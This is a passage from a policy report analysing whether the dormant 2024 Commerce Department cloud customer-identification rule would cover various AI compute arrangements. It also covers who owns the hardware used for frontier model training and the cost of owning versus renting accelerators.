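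The Department of Commerce has shown little sign of planning to use even the authority it still has. Its *Statement of Regulatory and Deregulatory Priorities* for fiscal year 2026 names three main actions for the Bureau of Industry and Security, on AI export controls, copper tariffs and drones. *Tariffs, Trade Remedies, Export Controls Among Rules on DOC Docket* (2026), a summary of the department's agenda by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, does not list the proposed rule as pending, long-term, completed or withdrawn. The firm's summary of the spring 2025 agenda, *Exports, Trade Remedy Proceedings Among Rules on DOC Docket*, also omits it. The cloud computing rule in that summary concerns services supplied by companies under the influence of foreign adversaries, not the customers of American clouds.

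These summaries cover only rules that affect international trade, so they do not prove that the proposal (identifying number RIN 0694-AJ35) has left the agenda. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, lists it as proposed and not enacted, based on a copy of the text from March 2025. As of December 2026, the rule appears dormant, with no known final version or formal withdrawal. The department has meanwhile used export controls to address some foreign access to chips, through the 2026 remote access rule.

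Executive Order 13984 requires the department only to "propose" regulations, which it did in January 2024, so it does not have to finalize them. It could finalize the customer identification program fairly directly after answering the objections about cost and privacy. The AI reports would probably need a new presidential order and a new proposal that includes the technical conditions missing from the first. Even then, the reports would cover only foreign customers unless Congress passed a broader law.

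## Which computing arrangements count as infrastructure as a service?

The 2024 proposed rule may be dormant, but a new version would probably keep its definition of infrastructure as a service (IaaS), because that definition comes from Executive Order 13984, which is still in force. The definition clearly includes a cluster that a developer rents from a cloud company, even if no other customer ever uses the machines. It probably excludes colocation and building leases when the developer owns the servers. Arrangements in which one company owns the chips and another runs or uses them are harder to classify, because the answer can depend on the wording of the contract.

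### The parts of the definition

An IaaS product must be "offered to a consumer" and provide "processing, storage, networks, or other fundamental computing resources". It must also let the consumer run "software that is not predefined", including operating systems and applications.

The definition covers services offered to organizations as well as households, even though it uses the word "consumer." The Bureau of Industry and Security left that word undefined, but it defined a "customer" as any individual or entity that contracts with a provider for an account. An account is a formal business relationship for supplying IaaS in which transactions are recorded. Nothing in these definitions requires a public offer or more than one customer, so a contract negotiated with a single developer can qualify. However, one party must offer the service to another, so a company that only uses its own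 machines does not qualify.

The resources in the list are joined by "or", so a product that supplies only storage, or only a network, can meet that part of the definition.

The requirement about software drew the most complaints. The i2Coalition objected that the department had defined neither "software" nor "predefined", and warned that if the requirement were read broadly, every blog-hosting platform would have to check its users' identities. The Motion Picture Association had already argued that web hosting and domain name registration qualified. Frontier training on rented machines is easier to classify because the developer normally brings its own training code.

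It is less clear whether a managed platform counts, since the developer supplies the training code but the provider controls the operating system. The words "including operating systems and applications" might mean that the customer must be able to install both, or that either is enough. BSA asked the department to clearly exclude platform and software services. If the department agreed, a foreign developer could train on a managed platform without going through the identification program.

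Under the definition, the consumer "typically" does not manage or control "most" of the underlying hardware, but does control the operating systems, storage and applications. The word "typically" makes this a description of the normal case, not a strict condition. The definition expressly includes managed and unmanaged services, virtual machines and bare-metal servers, so a dedicated cluster counts even if the customer installs all the software.

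In its explanation of the rule, the bureau added that the definition includes every service in which the consumer contracts with a third party for access to hardware that the consumer does not manage or control. This helps providers determine whether they are covered, but a service that doesn't fit this description could still meet the definition. A court would start with the definition itself, since the explanation would not become part of the regulation.

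The order describes its target more simply. As quoted by the law firm Steptoe on LexBlog in 2021, it says IaaS lets people use "servers offered for rent or lease" without being responsible for maintaining them or paying their operating costs. The Commerce Department repeated this description in a press release that year and treated IaaS as another name for cloud computing. The description doesn't fit a landlord or colocation operator well if the tenant has bought the servers and pays to run them.

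Lawyers disagreed about the definition's breadth. Wiley's *A Final Trump EO Would Regulate Cloud Software and Remote Computing Services* called the order's wording potentially sweeping, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) called the proposed definition intentionally expansive. But Wilson Sonsini's *First Proposed Rules Under Biden AI Order* expected it to cover a comparatively narrow group, such as well-known hyperscalers, "certain data center operators" and some providers of core internet services. The number of firms covered is also unclear. i2Coalition noted that the official industry category closest to the definition contains more than 17,000 firms, while the department's low estimate was 25.

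### Comparison with the standard technical definition

Much of the order's wording comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency. NIST's definition of IaaS, reproduced in a glossary by the records research project InterPARES Trust, also refers to processing, storage, networks and other fundamental computing resources. The consumer can run "arbitrary" software and does not manage or control the underlying cloud infrastructure. The order qualifies this last point with "typically" and "most", which makes it easier to include customers who have some control over the hardware.

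A larger difference is that NIST treats IaaS as one kind of cloud computing, and defines cloud computing separately. NIST describes a shared pool of resources that customers can obtain quickly and with little contact with the provider. It lists five essential characteristics:

- customers can obtain resources themselves, on demand
- they can reach the resources over a network
- the provider pools its resources among customers
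- capacity can expand and contract rapidly
- the provider meters use

A dedicated frontier cluster would have trouble meeting NIST's full definition of cloud computing. The customer negotiates for months with a sales team, nobody else shares the machines, and the number of accelerators may stay fixed for years. The cluster would meet the conditions on network access and metering but arguably none of the others. The department's proposed definition omits these conditions, so it covers the cluster. If the department had copied NIST's, the companies that rent out the largest clusters would have had a decent argument that they were not selling cloud computing.

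NIST's definition is broader than the proposed rule's in one respect, because it includes private clouds, which serve a single organization and may belong to it. A developer that divides its own data center among its research teams could therefore be running a cloud under NIST's definition. The arrangement would count as infrastructure as a service under the proposed rule only if the developer also had a customer with a contract.

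### The six arrangements

The six arrangements differ in what the other company supplies and who controls the accelerators. The condition about predefined software does not distinguish them, because the developer runs its own software in all six. The table assumes the ownership pattern described earlier, in which the developer owns the servers in the last four arrangements.

| Arrangement | Is there an offer to the developer? | Computing resources supplied | Who controls the accelerators? | Is it IaaS? |
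|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared hyperscale cloud | Yes | Processing, storage and networks | Cloud company | Yes |
| Dedicated cluster | Yes | Processing, storage and networks | Mostly the cloud company | Yes, including bare metal |
| Colocation | Yes | At most a network | Developer | Probably not |
| Wholesale lease | Yes | Usually none | Developer | Almost certainly not |
| Build-to-suit lease | Yes | Usually none | Developer | Almost certainly not |
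| Owned facility | No | None | Developer | No |

Even if an arrangement counts as infrastructure as a service, the proposed duties would apply only if the provider was American and the customer, or one of its beneficial owners, was foreign.

The classification in the last row is the most certain, because nobody sells the developer any computing. The developer buys power from an electricity company and may buy a connection from a telecom company, but neither company provides access to the accelerators.

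### Does a colocation operator supply a network?

The best argument for including colocation depends on the word "networks" in the definition. INCOMPAS says colocation customers can rent bandwidth as well as equipment and space. Space is not a computing resource, but bandwidth could be, and a network alone is enough to meet the definition. The definition also covers products "with which" a customer can run its software, which is looser than requiring the software to run on the provider's machines. A tenant needs the operator's network to reach its servers from outside, so it arguably runs its software with that network.

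The bureau's examples strengthen this argument. It wrote that the definition would include content delivery networks, which keep copies of web content close to users, as well as proxy services and the systems that translate domain names into network addresses. i2Coalition replied that customers cannot meaningfully install and run their own software on these services. If the bureau is nevertheless right to include them, it is hard to see why the same limitation should exclude a colocation operator's network. The definition also includes unmanaged products, where the provider only has to keep the product available, and keeping connections available is a large part of a colocation operator's job.

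But this argument would include too much. An ordinary internet connection is also a network that a customer can use while running any software it likes, so every internet service provider would be selling IaaS, and the order's description of rented servers would make no sense. The description of control also weighs against it, because a colocation tenant chooses, owns and configures the accelerators, the most important hardware in the arrangement, and doesn't need anyone to give it access to them.

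Colocation without any rented equipment therefore probably falls outside the definition, though the bureau left some room for doubt. i2Coalition asked for more precise definitions of "software" and "predefined". Those would help a blog host, but they would not settle whether the rule covers a colocation operator, whose tenant plainly runs its own software. A sentence excluding operators that supply only space, power, cooling and connections would settle it. The department could have added one in a final rule, since it had asked for comments on which categories of products the definition covered.

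If the operator rents the tenant even a few servers along with the space, those servers are an IaaS product, and the operator would have to identify a foreign tenant before supplying them. The tenant's own accelerators in the next rack would still be outside the definition, but the operator would at least know who owned the company using them.

The argument about networks is even weaker for wholesale and build-to-suit leases, because the tenant often buys connections directly from telecom companies and the landlord supplies a building with power and cooling. The order uses "lessee or sub-lessee" to mean someone who leases IaaS products, which doesn't describe a tenant that leases a building rather than servers.

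A company that sells both cloud services and data center space may have a wider duty than one that only leases space. The duty to identify customers covers only those with an account for an IaaS product. But the duty to report AI training applies to IaaS providers, and the rule defines a transaction as any transfer of value, including an exchange for a good or service. A specialized AI cloud that leased an empty hall to a foreign developer might therefore have to report the lease if it knew the developer would train a sufficiently large model there. A landlord with no cloud business would not have to report the same lease.

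The bureau may not have intended this wider reading. The title of the proposed regulations refers to the use of providers' "products" for training large AI models, which suggests that the bureau meant training on the IaaS itself. Still, the definitions give the wider reading some support, and a cautious cloud company would probably ask the department before ignoring it.

### When the landlord runs the tenant's servers

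A data center operator may do no more work on its tenants' machines than replacing failed parts when asked. But it could also order and install the servers, configure the system software and monitor for faults around the clock, while the tenant's engineers log in remotely. For those engineers, the arrangement would be much like renting a bare-metal cluster.

If the landlord also owns the servers, the arrangement is IaaS, even if the contract is called a lease, because the landlord supplies processing and maintains the hardware while the tenant runs its own software. Wilson Sonsini probably meant this kind of business when it included certain data center operators. In a December 2025 advisory in the National Law Review, the law firm Greenberg Traurig similarly distinguished, for export controls, between operators that only host their tenants' GPU servers and those that provide GPUs as a service.

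The arrangement is harder to classify when the tenant owns the servers but leaves all the work to the landlord. One argument for coverage is that the tenant does not manage the hardware and may have little practical control over it. The definition also expressly includes services in which the provider handles some configuration or maintenance.

However, a tenant that owns its servers can usually dismiss the landlord that operates them, sell the servers or move them to another building. The tenant therefore still controls the hardware, even if it does not manage it day to day, whereas the bureau's explanation concerns consumers who neither manage nor control the hardware. The tenant also bears the loss when an accelerator fails, and it buys labor from the landlord rather than processing capacity, which it already owns. i2Coalition likewise presumed that the rule's "direct providers" both own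 and operate the equipment, and this landlord only operates it.

The case against coverage is stronger, but an exemption makes little sense as policy. An operator that maintains the whole cluster could notice a frontier training run about as easily as a cloud company could, yet it would have no duty to identify the tenant or report the run. The parties could even change whether the arrangement is covered without moving a machine, if the landlord sold the servers to the tenant in installments and kept maintaining them.

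### Chips that a financing company owns

A developer may want its own cluster without paying for all of it at once. Investors and lenders can form a separate company whose only purpose is to buy the accelerators and lease them to the developer for several years. The developer installs the accelerators in its own building or in rented space. It uses and controls them as an owner would, although the leasing company has legal title.

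A financing company's lease of servers to a developer is the most borderline case under the proposed definition. The order describes IaaS as servers for rent or lease, and the developer can run any software on the leased servers. The lease could qualify even though the lessor does not maintain the servers, because the definition includes unmanaged products. The developer's control over the hardware does not automatically exclude the lease either, because the definition describes only what is "typically" the case.

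The main objection is that the lease supplies equipment, whereas IaaS supplies the use of equipment that someone else keeps running. If the developer must house, power, insure and repair the machines, and pay rent even when they are broken, it has the responsibilities that the order describes IaaS customers as avoiding. The lessor may have no engineers and no connection to the cluster. Such a lease probably falls outside the definition. If the lessor instead promises working machines and hires a contractor to keep them running, the arrangement is close to an unmanaged bare-metal service and probably falls inside the definition.

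A financing company could still provide useful information if the department decided to cover it. The company knows who the lessee is, how many accelerators are leased and for how long. A three-year lease of 100,000 H100s, for example, allows at most about 9.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which is 95 times the 10²⁶ threshold that BSA proposed. The company could tell from the contract that the lessee could exceed the threshold, but not whether it had done so in a single training run.

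Many leases will also involve a specialized AI cloud. The financing company leases the accelerators to the cloud company, which rents them to the developer as a dedicated cluster. It is uncertain whether the first lease counts as IaaS, but this matters little here because the cloud company provides ordinary IaaS to the developer. If the first lease also counted, an American cloud company would become a reseller, and the rule treats American resellers as providers themselves.

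Whether the duties apply may depend on where investors form the financing company. If a cluster in Texas is IaaS at all, it is a US IaaS product, because the definition includes anything operated within the United States. But the duties fall on US providers, and a company formed in Ireland is not one unless it counts as a person "located in the United States". It is unclear whether owning machines in Texas is enough. An Irish company with no American office or staff could argue that only its property was there.

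Some developers might choose such a structure to avoid screening. The rule's definition of a transaction includes arrangements designed to evade the special measures against hackers, but that wording does not extend to the identification program or the reports on AI training.

### Joint ventures and affiliates

Several companies may also own a cluster jointly. For example, a developer and an investment fund might form a joint venture that owns the data center and the accelerators, and the developer pays it for computing time. The proposed rule's definition of an "entity" includes joint ventures, so the venture can be a provider with the developer as its customer. The rule has no exception for a customer that owns part of its provider. If the joint venture both owns and runs the machines, the arrangement looks like an ordinary dedicated cluster and should count as IaaS.

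There is no IaaS account if the joint venture trains the model itself, because it uses its own machines and nobody rents computing. The partners instead receive a share of the business or a license to the finished model. They could therefore take a cluster outside the definition by changing what the joint venture sells, while keeping the same chips, staff and building.

An affiliate that serves only its parent is a harder case. A foreign developer might set up a Delaware subsidiary to own and run a data center in Ohio, train its models there, and pay the subsidiary under a written agreement. On a literal reading, the subsidiary is an American company that supplies computing to a foreign customer, and the agreement creates an account because it is a formal relationship with recorded payments. The subsidiary would then have to verify its parent's identity and report the parent's training runs.

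However, it seems strained to say that a subsidiary "offers" a product to the parent that created it and controls everything it does. Screening would also do little to identify the customer, since the subsidiary already knows who its parent is. But screening could still produce a report to the government, which was the purpose of the AI provisions. The bureau also treated companies in the same group as separate when it decided that an American provider's foreign subsidiaries were not US providers, so it would be inconsistent to treat a group as a single company only when that helped the group avoid a report.

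The literal reading is therefore plausible, though a court could easily decide that an "offer" requires some dealing with outsiders. In practice, the parent could easily avoid its effect. The parent could own the Ohio data center directly, which would leave no second company to contract with, or it could let the subsidiary train the models and own the results. The definition of an entity includes a "subgroup", which might suggest that one division could be another's customer, but a company cannot normally make a contract with itself.

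Whether an affiliate counts would matter to American developers mainly under a future law that covered domestic customers. Under such a law, leading developers could put their chips in subsidiaries and argue that they were not offering a service to anyone.

### The Stored Communications Act's narrower wording

The Stored Communications Act, the 1986 law that critics cited against the AI reports, regulates a "remote computing service", which means providing computer storage or processing to the public through an electronic communications system. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, told the department in its comments (CDT (2024)) that this was very similar to the proposed definition of an IaaS provider.

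The two definitions overlap for ordinary cloud companies, but the older one gives clearer answers in several hard cases. It covers storage and processing but not networks, so it excludes a colocation operator that supplies only space, power and a connection. It also excludes an affiliate that works only for its parent, because the affiliate does not serve the public. If a developer leases accelerators and installs them in its own building, the lease is excluded because the lessor is not providing a remote service, even if it owns every chip.

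The words "to the public" might also exclude a company formed to build and run a single cluster for one frontier developer. A hyperscaler that rents clusters to anyone who can pay serves the public, even when one customer has a whole cluster to itself. The proposed definition fits the single-customer company better because it requires only an offer to "a consumer".

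## Who owns the machines that train frontier models today?

The five leading American AI developers rent about half of the computing power they use, and OpenAI and Anthropic do nearly all of the renting. Google, Meta and xAI (Elon Musk's AI company, now part of SpaceX) train mostly on machines that they or their parent companies own. A large part of frontier training was therefore never in a rented cloud. Some of the deals that developers signed in 2026 move toward renting, and others move toward owning.

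### The largest sites

The best public figures come from Epoch AI, which combines satellite images with permits and company disclosures. Its *AI data centers* covers 99 sites with a combined 15.7 gigawatts of IT power, the electricity the computing hardware can draw, excluding cooling. The table shows the five largest in November 2026 and xAI's older site, Colossus 1, whose figures come from Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*.

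| Site | IT power | Owner of the chips | Users | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | 1,246 MW | xAI | xAI, Anthropic, Cursor | Owned facility for xAI, rented clusters for the others |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | 1,037 MW | Amazon | Anthropic | Dedicated cluster |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | 824 MW | Oracle | OpenAI | Dedicated cluster in buildings that Oracle leases |
| Prometheus, Ohio | 676 MW | Meta | Meta | Owned facility |
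| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | 636 MW | Microsoft | OpenAI, Microsoft | Probably a dedicated cluster for OpenAI |
| Colossus 1, Tennessee | 340 MW | xAI | Anthropic | Dedicated cluster |

These numbers are rough. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, about 80% of its power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so Colossus 2 could plausibly have anywhere from 890 to 1,740 megawatts. The ranking also changes quickly. That chart, dated 6 November, still listed Colossus 2 at only 946 megawatts and ranked New Carlisle first.

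Chip ownership matters most for customer screening, but other companies may own the building or supply the power. Abilene involves the longest chain of companies. According to Baxtel's *OpenAI*, an entry in a data center directory, the developer Crusoe built eight buildings on Lancium's campus and leases them to Oracle, which runs the machines for OpenAI. The local utility is AEP Texas, and Cleanview's *Stargate Abilene* adds that the site has its own large gas generators. Only Oracle sells computing to OpenAI, so only Oracle would have OpenAI as a customer to screen.

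Ownership is simpler at New Carlisle, where Amazon built the campus to supply Anthropic, filled it with its own Trainium accelerators, and presumably buys the power too. Meta owns Prometheus. According to GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026), the site began as a conventional data center in 2017 and switched to frontier AI in early 2025. A company that already owns data centers can make that switch without leasing space from another company.

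Colossus 2 comes closest to complete ownership. xAI owns the chips, though it shares the site with paying customers. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, xAI got power quickly by installing gas turbines just across the state border in Mississippi. Cleanview reports that when opponents asked a court in May 2026 to shut the turbines down, xAI replied that its data centers could not currently function without them.

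### OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, a specialized AI cloud, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Cloud companies own virtually all of the computing fleet OpenAI uses, which grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. OpenAI used more than 100,000 GPUs at a Texas site, probably Abilene, for its largest training run to date.

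OpenAI is the user, not the owner, of the sites in its $500 billion Stargate data center project, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*. Construction was under way at seven American sites by April 2026, with Oracle listed as the owner at five and the Japanese investment company SoftBank at the other two. Oracle may rent several of its sites from other companies. For example, Converge Digest's *OpenAI Infrastructure Tracker* names Vantage Data Centers among the partners at a planned 1.4-gigawatt site in Shackelford County, Texas. The SoftBank sites are harder to classify, because SoftBank is not an established cloud company and might leave OpenAI to run the machines.

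Anthropic had about 1.4 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025, according to a memo OpenAI wrote for its own investors. The memo may be biased, but Epoch AI found the figure consistent with what it knows of Amazon's sites. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic must pay Google at least $121.3 billion, Amazon $110 billion and Microsoft $44.9 billion, even if it leaves the capacity unused. *Anthropic's Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (2026) reports that the contracts cover up to 5 gigawatts from Amazon and another 5 from Google and the chip designer Broadcom.

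Anthropic, which rents these machines, spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, most of it on research and development and less than a third on serving customers (Downing 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*).

Anthropic will also lease the computing it gets through "Anthropic Direct", a plan that sounds like leaving the cloud. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports that the company began signing purchase commitments and leases under the plan around 30 September 2026. Its partners will find the land, power and buildings, manage the data centers, and lease the computing to Anthropic for five years at a total rent of $125.2 billion before interest. Anthropic expects these deals to become a growing share of its computing spending, partly because its present suppliers are also its competitors.

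Despite the name, Anthropic will own little of the hardware under Anthropic Direct. If the partners own and maintain the accelerators, Anthropic will be renting a dedicated cluster, and the partners will be selling IaaS. If a financing company owns the chips and Anthropic is responsible for them, the arrangement is the borderline kind of lease that probably falls outside the 2024 proposed rule. Anthropic could also buy some chips itself. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that Anthropic planned to buy a large number of Google's TPUs in 2026. The published terms do not make clear how much of the plan will fall into each category.

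Judging by its accounts, Anthropic has so far mainly rented its machines. It spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, but by the end of June it had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started, according to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026). Some of its power deals run for 20 years, about four times as long as its chip leases. The shorter chip leases would make it easier to change chip suppliers later, or to buy its own chips. By 10 November, its purchase and lease obligations had reached $900.9 billion, mostly for computing, according to *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (EconoTimes, 2026).

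### Google, Meta and xAI

Google, which is both a cloud provider and a frontier developer, probably owns more AI computing than any other company. Its chief financial officer has said that Google Cloud received about half of Google's machine learning capacity in 2025. Not all of that half goes to outsiders, because Google Cloud also runs some of Google's own models for business customers. Epoch AI estimates that Google DeepMind, its AI lab, used 46% of Google's operating fleet at the end of 2025, with a range of 32% to 67%.

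No Google site is among the five largest, because Google spreads its machines widely. Epoch AI's data include 17 Google sites, and the 15 that should have been operating by November 2026 had a combined capacity of roughly 2.2 million H100 equivalents. One of the 17, Goodnight, should reach 2 million on its own by October 2027. When DeepMind trains on these machines, it uses its parent's hardware rather than buying computing from a separate company.

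Microsoft and Amazon also train their own models, but Epoch AI thinks their labs are much less advanced than Google's and use much less computing power.

Meta had no cloud business during this period. It trained Llama 3 405B, its leading model of 2024, on 16,000 H100s and built a cluster of 100,000 H100s later that year. Epoch AI estimates that Meta's frontier AI division uses about half of Meta's fleet (possibly anywhere from a third to four-fifths), while much of the rest selects posts and ads for Facebook and Instagram.

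Meta's next large site, Hyperion in Louisiana, will have a more complicated ownership structure. It should have about 1,632 megawatts of IT power in 2028. TensorFeed, a website that tracks AI infrastructure, describes it as a $27 billion joint venture owned 80% by the investment firm Blue Owl and 20% by Meta, with the utility Entergy building ten gas-fired plants to supply it. Epoch AI lists Meta as the owner of the chips. The arrangement therefore most resembles a build-to-suit lease, with Meta renting from a company it partly owns. The venture would have no computing to sell to Meta, so cloud customer screening would not apply to the site.

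Meta has also become a cloud customer. Since late 2025 it has agreed to pay CoreWeave $14.2 billion, Google $10 billion and the specialized cloud company Nebius $3 billion for computing over five or six years, and it reportedly has a $20 billion deal with Oracle. Little of this capacity was running at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's central estimate is 91,000 H100 equivalents, about 9% of what Meta's frontier division used, but Epoch gives a one-in-four chance that the figure was zero.

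Before SpaceX acquired it, xAI was the only major company devoted purely to AI that owned most of the computing it used. A cloud screening scheme would therefore mostly have missed the company that trained Grok 4, the model with the largest known training run in Epoch AI's database. xAI also uses colocation on a small scale. According to Globaia (2026), which republishes Epoch AI's data, it keeps about 12,400 of its own GPUs in part of an Atlanta building that the data center company QTS rents to several tenants. That cluster draws about 17 megawatts and is tiny compared with Colossus 2.

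In 2026, xAI also became a cloud provider. In May, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, and it has since taken part of Colossus 2. Forlini puts the value of Anthropic's contracts with SpaceX at up to $120.5 billion through 2029, more than Anthropic's minimum commitment to Amazon. Google signed up in June. It will pay $920 million a month from October 2026 to June 2029, or about $30 billion in all, according to a SpaceX filing quoted in Robonomics' *SpaceX*. Robonomics estimates that Google and Anthropic together have leased about 205,000 of Colossus 2's 550,000 GPUs.

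These contracts made xAI an IaaS provider; before them, it used Colossus 1 only for itself. Although the chips have not moved, SpaceX would now have to determine whether its customers are foreign under a rule like the 2024 proposal.

### How much of frontier capacity each group has

Epoch AI's estimates of the computing each of the five developers used at the end of 2025, including research, training and inference, add up to about 6.1 million H100 equivalents. Alternatively, adding up the sites where Epoch AI lists one of the five as a user gives about 9.8 million for November 2026. The table compares the results.

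| Group | Developers | Share of computing used, end of 2025 | Share of capacity at known sites, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers that rent | OpenAI, Anthropic | 48% | 47% |
| Cloud company that trains its own models | Google | 26% | 22% |
| Developers that own their machines | Meta, xAI | 26% | 31% |

The agreement is encouraging, but the shares are still imprecise. Epoch AI's range is 1.0 to 2.5 million H100 equivalents for Google DeepMind and 0.6 to 1.6 million for Meta. If the errors in the five estimates are independent, each of the 2025 shares could easily be ten percentage points too high or too low.

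The count by site also omits smaller and undiscovered sites, and some of its figures are projections that Epoch AI made in mid-2026. It assigns all of the Fairwater sites to OpenAI, although Microsoft uses them too, and all of Colossus 2 to xAI. If Robonomics is right about the leases and the leased fraction has stayed the same as the site has grown, counting the leased part of Colossus 2 as rented would raise the rented share to about 53%.

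Neither measure shows where training takes place. A developer that owns half of its machines, rents the rest, and uses half of the total for inference could do all of its frontier training on either the owned or the rented half. xAI might rent out its older chips and keep the newest for training. Owners do not publish which machines are used for training, so total capacity is only a rough guide to each group's share of frontier training.

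About half of this capacity has an outside seller that could screen customers. The 2024 proposed rule would have required very little of that screening, because it focused on foreign customers, and OpenAI and Anthropic are American. A broader law that covered domestic customers, as Heim and colleagues wanted, would have reached that half through the sellers, but it would have had to impose duties on the owners to reach the rest.

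### Is frontier training leaving the cloud?

Google and xAI were already using the largest AI data centers for themselves in 2024, which does not fit the idea that frontier training is only now moving out of the cloud. In August 2024, the largest site that Epoch AI tracked was a Google data center with about 80,000 H100 equivalents. xAI's Colossus 1 became the largest in September and remained so until June 2025. New Carlisle then overtook it and was the first site in the series used by a tenant. Since then, the largest site has sometimes been a rented one and sometimes one belonging to Meta or xAI.

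Developers that rent their compute did not fall behind in 2025 either. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined compute grew roughly fivefold, from about 600,000 H100 equivalents to 2.9 million, while Google DeepMind's grew a little less than fourfold. The comparison is weak because DeepMind's 2024 figure could be off by a factor of two, but it shows no sign of a move away from renting.

The largest companies also own a growing share of AI chips. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* finds that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. This is only indirect evidence about the cloud, because the total includes Meta and the machines Google keeps for itself. Most of these chips are also not used by frontier labs, as the title of Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute (yet)* indicates.

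The deals of 2026 are mixed evidence of a shift toward ownership. Colossus 1 went from owned to rented, and Google and Meta, which both build on an enormous scale, became customers of other providers. At Abilene, OpenAI pulled out of a planned expansion, and Epoch AI now lists Microsoft as both the owner and the user of that capacity. The main evidence for a shift is Anthropic Direct, whose $125.2 billion in rent is less than half of Anthropic's minimum commitments to the three hyperscalers. Anthropic and OpenAI might both own much more by 2028, but in late 2026 they were still overwhelmingly tenants.

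Much of frontier training has already moved physically from shared clouds, whose machines serve thousands of companies, to specialized facilities. Amazon, for example, built its New Carlisle campus, which exceeds a gigawatt, with one customer in mind. For screening purposes, this training is still in the cloud, because a separate company owns the chips and has a contract with the developer.

Specialized sites can make screening easier, because a provider with a single customer for an entire campus hardly needs a compute threshold to notice who might be training a frontier model. But the provider may also depend on that customer for much of its income, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft all own stakes in Anthropic. Heim and colleagues worried about this conflict of interest, which has grown as the contracts have become larger.

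### Chinese developers

The shares above leave out China, where public information is much poorer. Epoch AI's list of leading sites includes only one that it assigns to a Chinese developer, Alibaba's data center at Zhangbei, in Hebei province. Alibaba, a cloud company that trains its own models, owns the chips there and is their likely user. The site's IT power reached an estimated 169 megawatts in January 2026, about an eighth of what Colossus 2 has now.

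Zhangbei's computing power is much less certain than its electricity supply. One set of Epoch AI's figures puts it at about 130,000 H100 equivalents. The data Globaia copied in September 2026 put it at only about 32,000, based on the assumption that Alibaba filled the site with H20s, a weaker chip Nvidia designed to comply with US export controls. With the lower figure, a 100-day training run using the whole site at 40% of peak would reach about 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, barely above the threshold in Executive Order 14110.

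The list includes no site for DeepSeek, ByteDance or Moonshot, three other leading Chinese developers. They may own machines, rent them from Chinese clouds, or rent them abroad. Epoch AI thinks most chips owned by Chinese companies are probably in China, but its estimates exclude smuggled chips, and it notes that these companies can also rent computing power abroad.

This gap matters because Chinese companies are the customers that the 2024 proposed rule was most likely to affect. Screening could still identify them if they rent from an American cloud, but no American provider has anything to report if they train on their own chips in China. The hardest cases are large foreign data centers where outsiders don't know who the customer is. For example, Epoch AI expected the DayOne Nusajaya site in Johor, Malaysia, to reach about 490,000 H100 equivalents in October 2026, several times Epoch's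 highest estimate for Zhangbei. Epoch doesn't name the owner or the user of the Nusajaya chips.

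## When is owning cheaper than renting, and could new hardware change that?

Owning accelerators is cheaper than renting them if the developer uses them enough. At mid-2026 prices, a developer that borrowed at 10% would have to keep Nvidia's GB300 chips busy roughly 70% to 85% of the time to pay less than the going long-term rent. New hardware would lower that threshold only if it cut the cost of owning by more than it cut rents.

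### The break-even calculation

The cost of an owned accelerator, per hour of use, is

cost per hour used = (K × a + M) / (8,760 × u)

K is the capital cost of one accelerator, including its share of the network and the building. M is the yearly cost of power and operations, and u is the share of the year's 8,760 hours in which the developer uses the machine. The annual capital charge, a, is the fraction of K that the owner must earn each year to recover K with interest. For an interest rate r and a life of n years, a = r / (1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ). At 10% over four years, a is 0.315, so every $1,000 of hardware costs $315 a year.

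Suppose an accelerator has a capital cost of $50,000 and costs another $4,000 a year to run. The owner pays about $19,800 a year, or $2.26 for every hour of the year. If the same accelerator rents for $3 an hour, owning breaks even when the developer uses it 75% of the time (2.26 / 3). If the capital cost falls to $30,000 and the rent stays at $3, the owner pays $1.54 an hour and breaks even at 51% use.

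This comparison suits a customer who rents by the hour and pays only for the hours used. Frontier developers mostly sign "take-or-pay" contracts, under which they pay for the whole cluster whether they use it or not. The renter then pays for idle hours just as the owner does, so u drops out of the comparison. With the first set of numbers, owning for four years at $2.26 would save a developer about 25% compared with a four-year lease at $3, however busy the machines were.

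### Prices in 2026

The GB300 NVL72 is a rack of 72 Nvidia GPUs that work as one machine. Data Gravity's *How Much Does an NVIDIA NVL72 Cost?* (2026), an article in a newsletter on AI infrastructure, uses purchase orders to put the rack's price at just under $5.0 million. Delivery, installation and other extras bring the total to $5.68 million, or about $79,000 per GPU. Space in a colocation facility costs about $318,000 a year per rack, or $4,400 per GPU. These are prices for small orders, and hyperscalers pay less.

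Nishball, Cheang and Fong (2026), in *Nvidia GPU Debt Backstop Unleashes the AI Project Trinity*, put the rent for a GB300 at $6.75 an hour on a one-year contract and about $4.00 an hour at a fixed price for six years. They work for SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm that sells data on these prices. The table combines the two sets of figures and includes the colocation fee in M because the developer does not own the building.

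| Years of use | Interest rate | Cost per hour if always busy | Break-even use at $6.75 rent | Break-even use at $4.00 rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10% | $3.35 | 50% | 84% |
| 5 | 5.9% | $2.64 | 39% | 66% |
| 5 | 10% | $2.88 | 43% | 72% |
| 5 | 15% | $3.19 | 47% | 80% |
| 6 | 10% | $2.57 | 38% | 64% |

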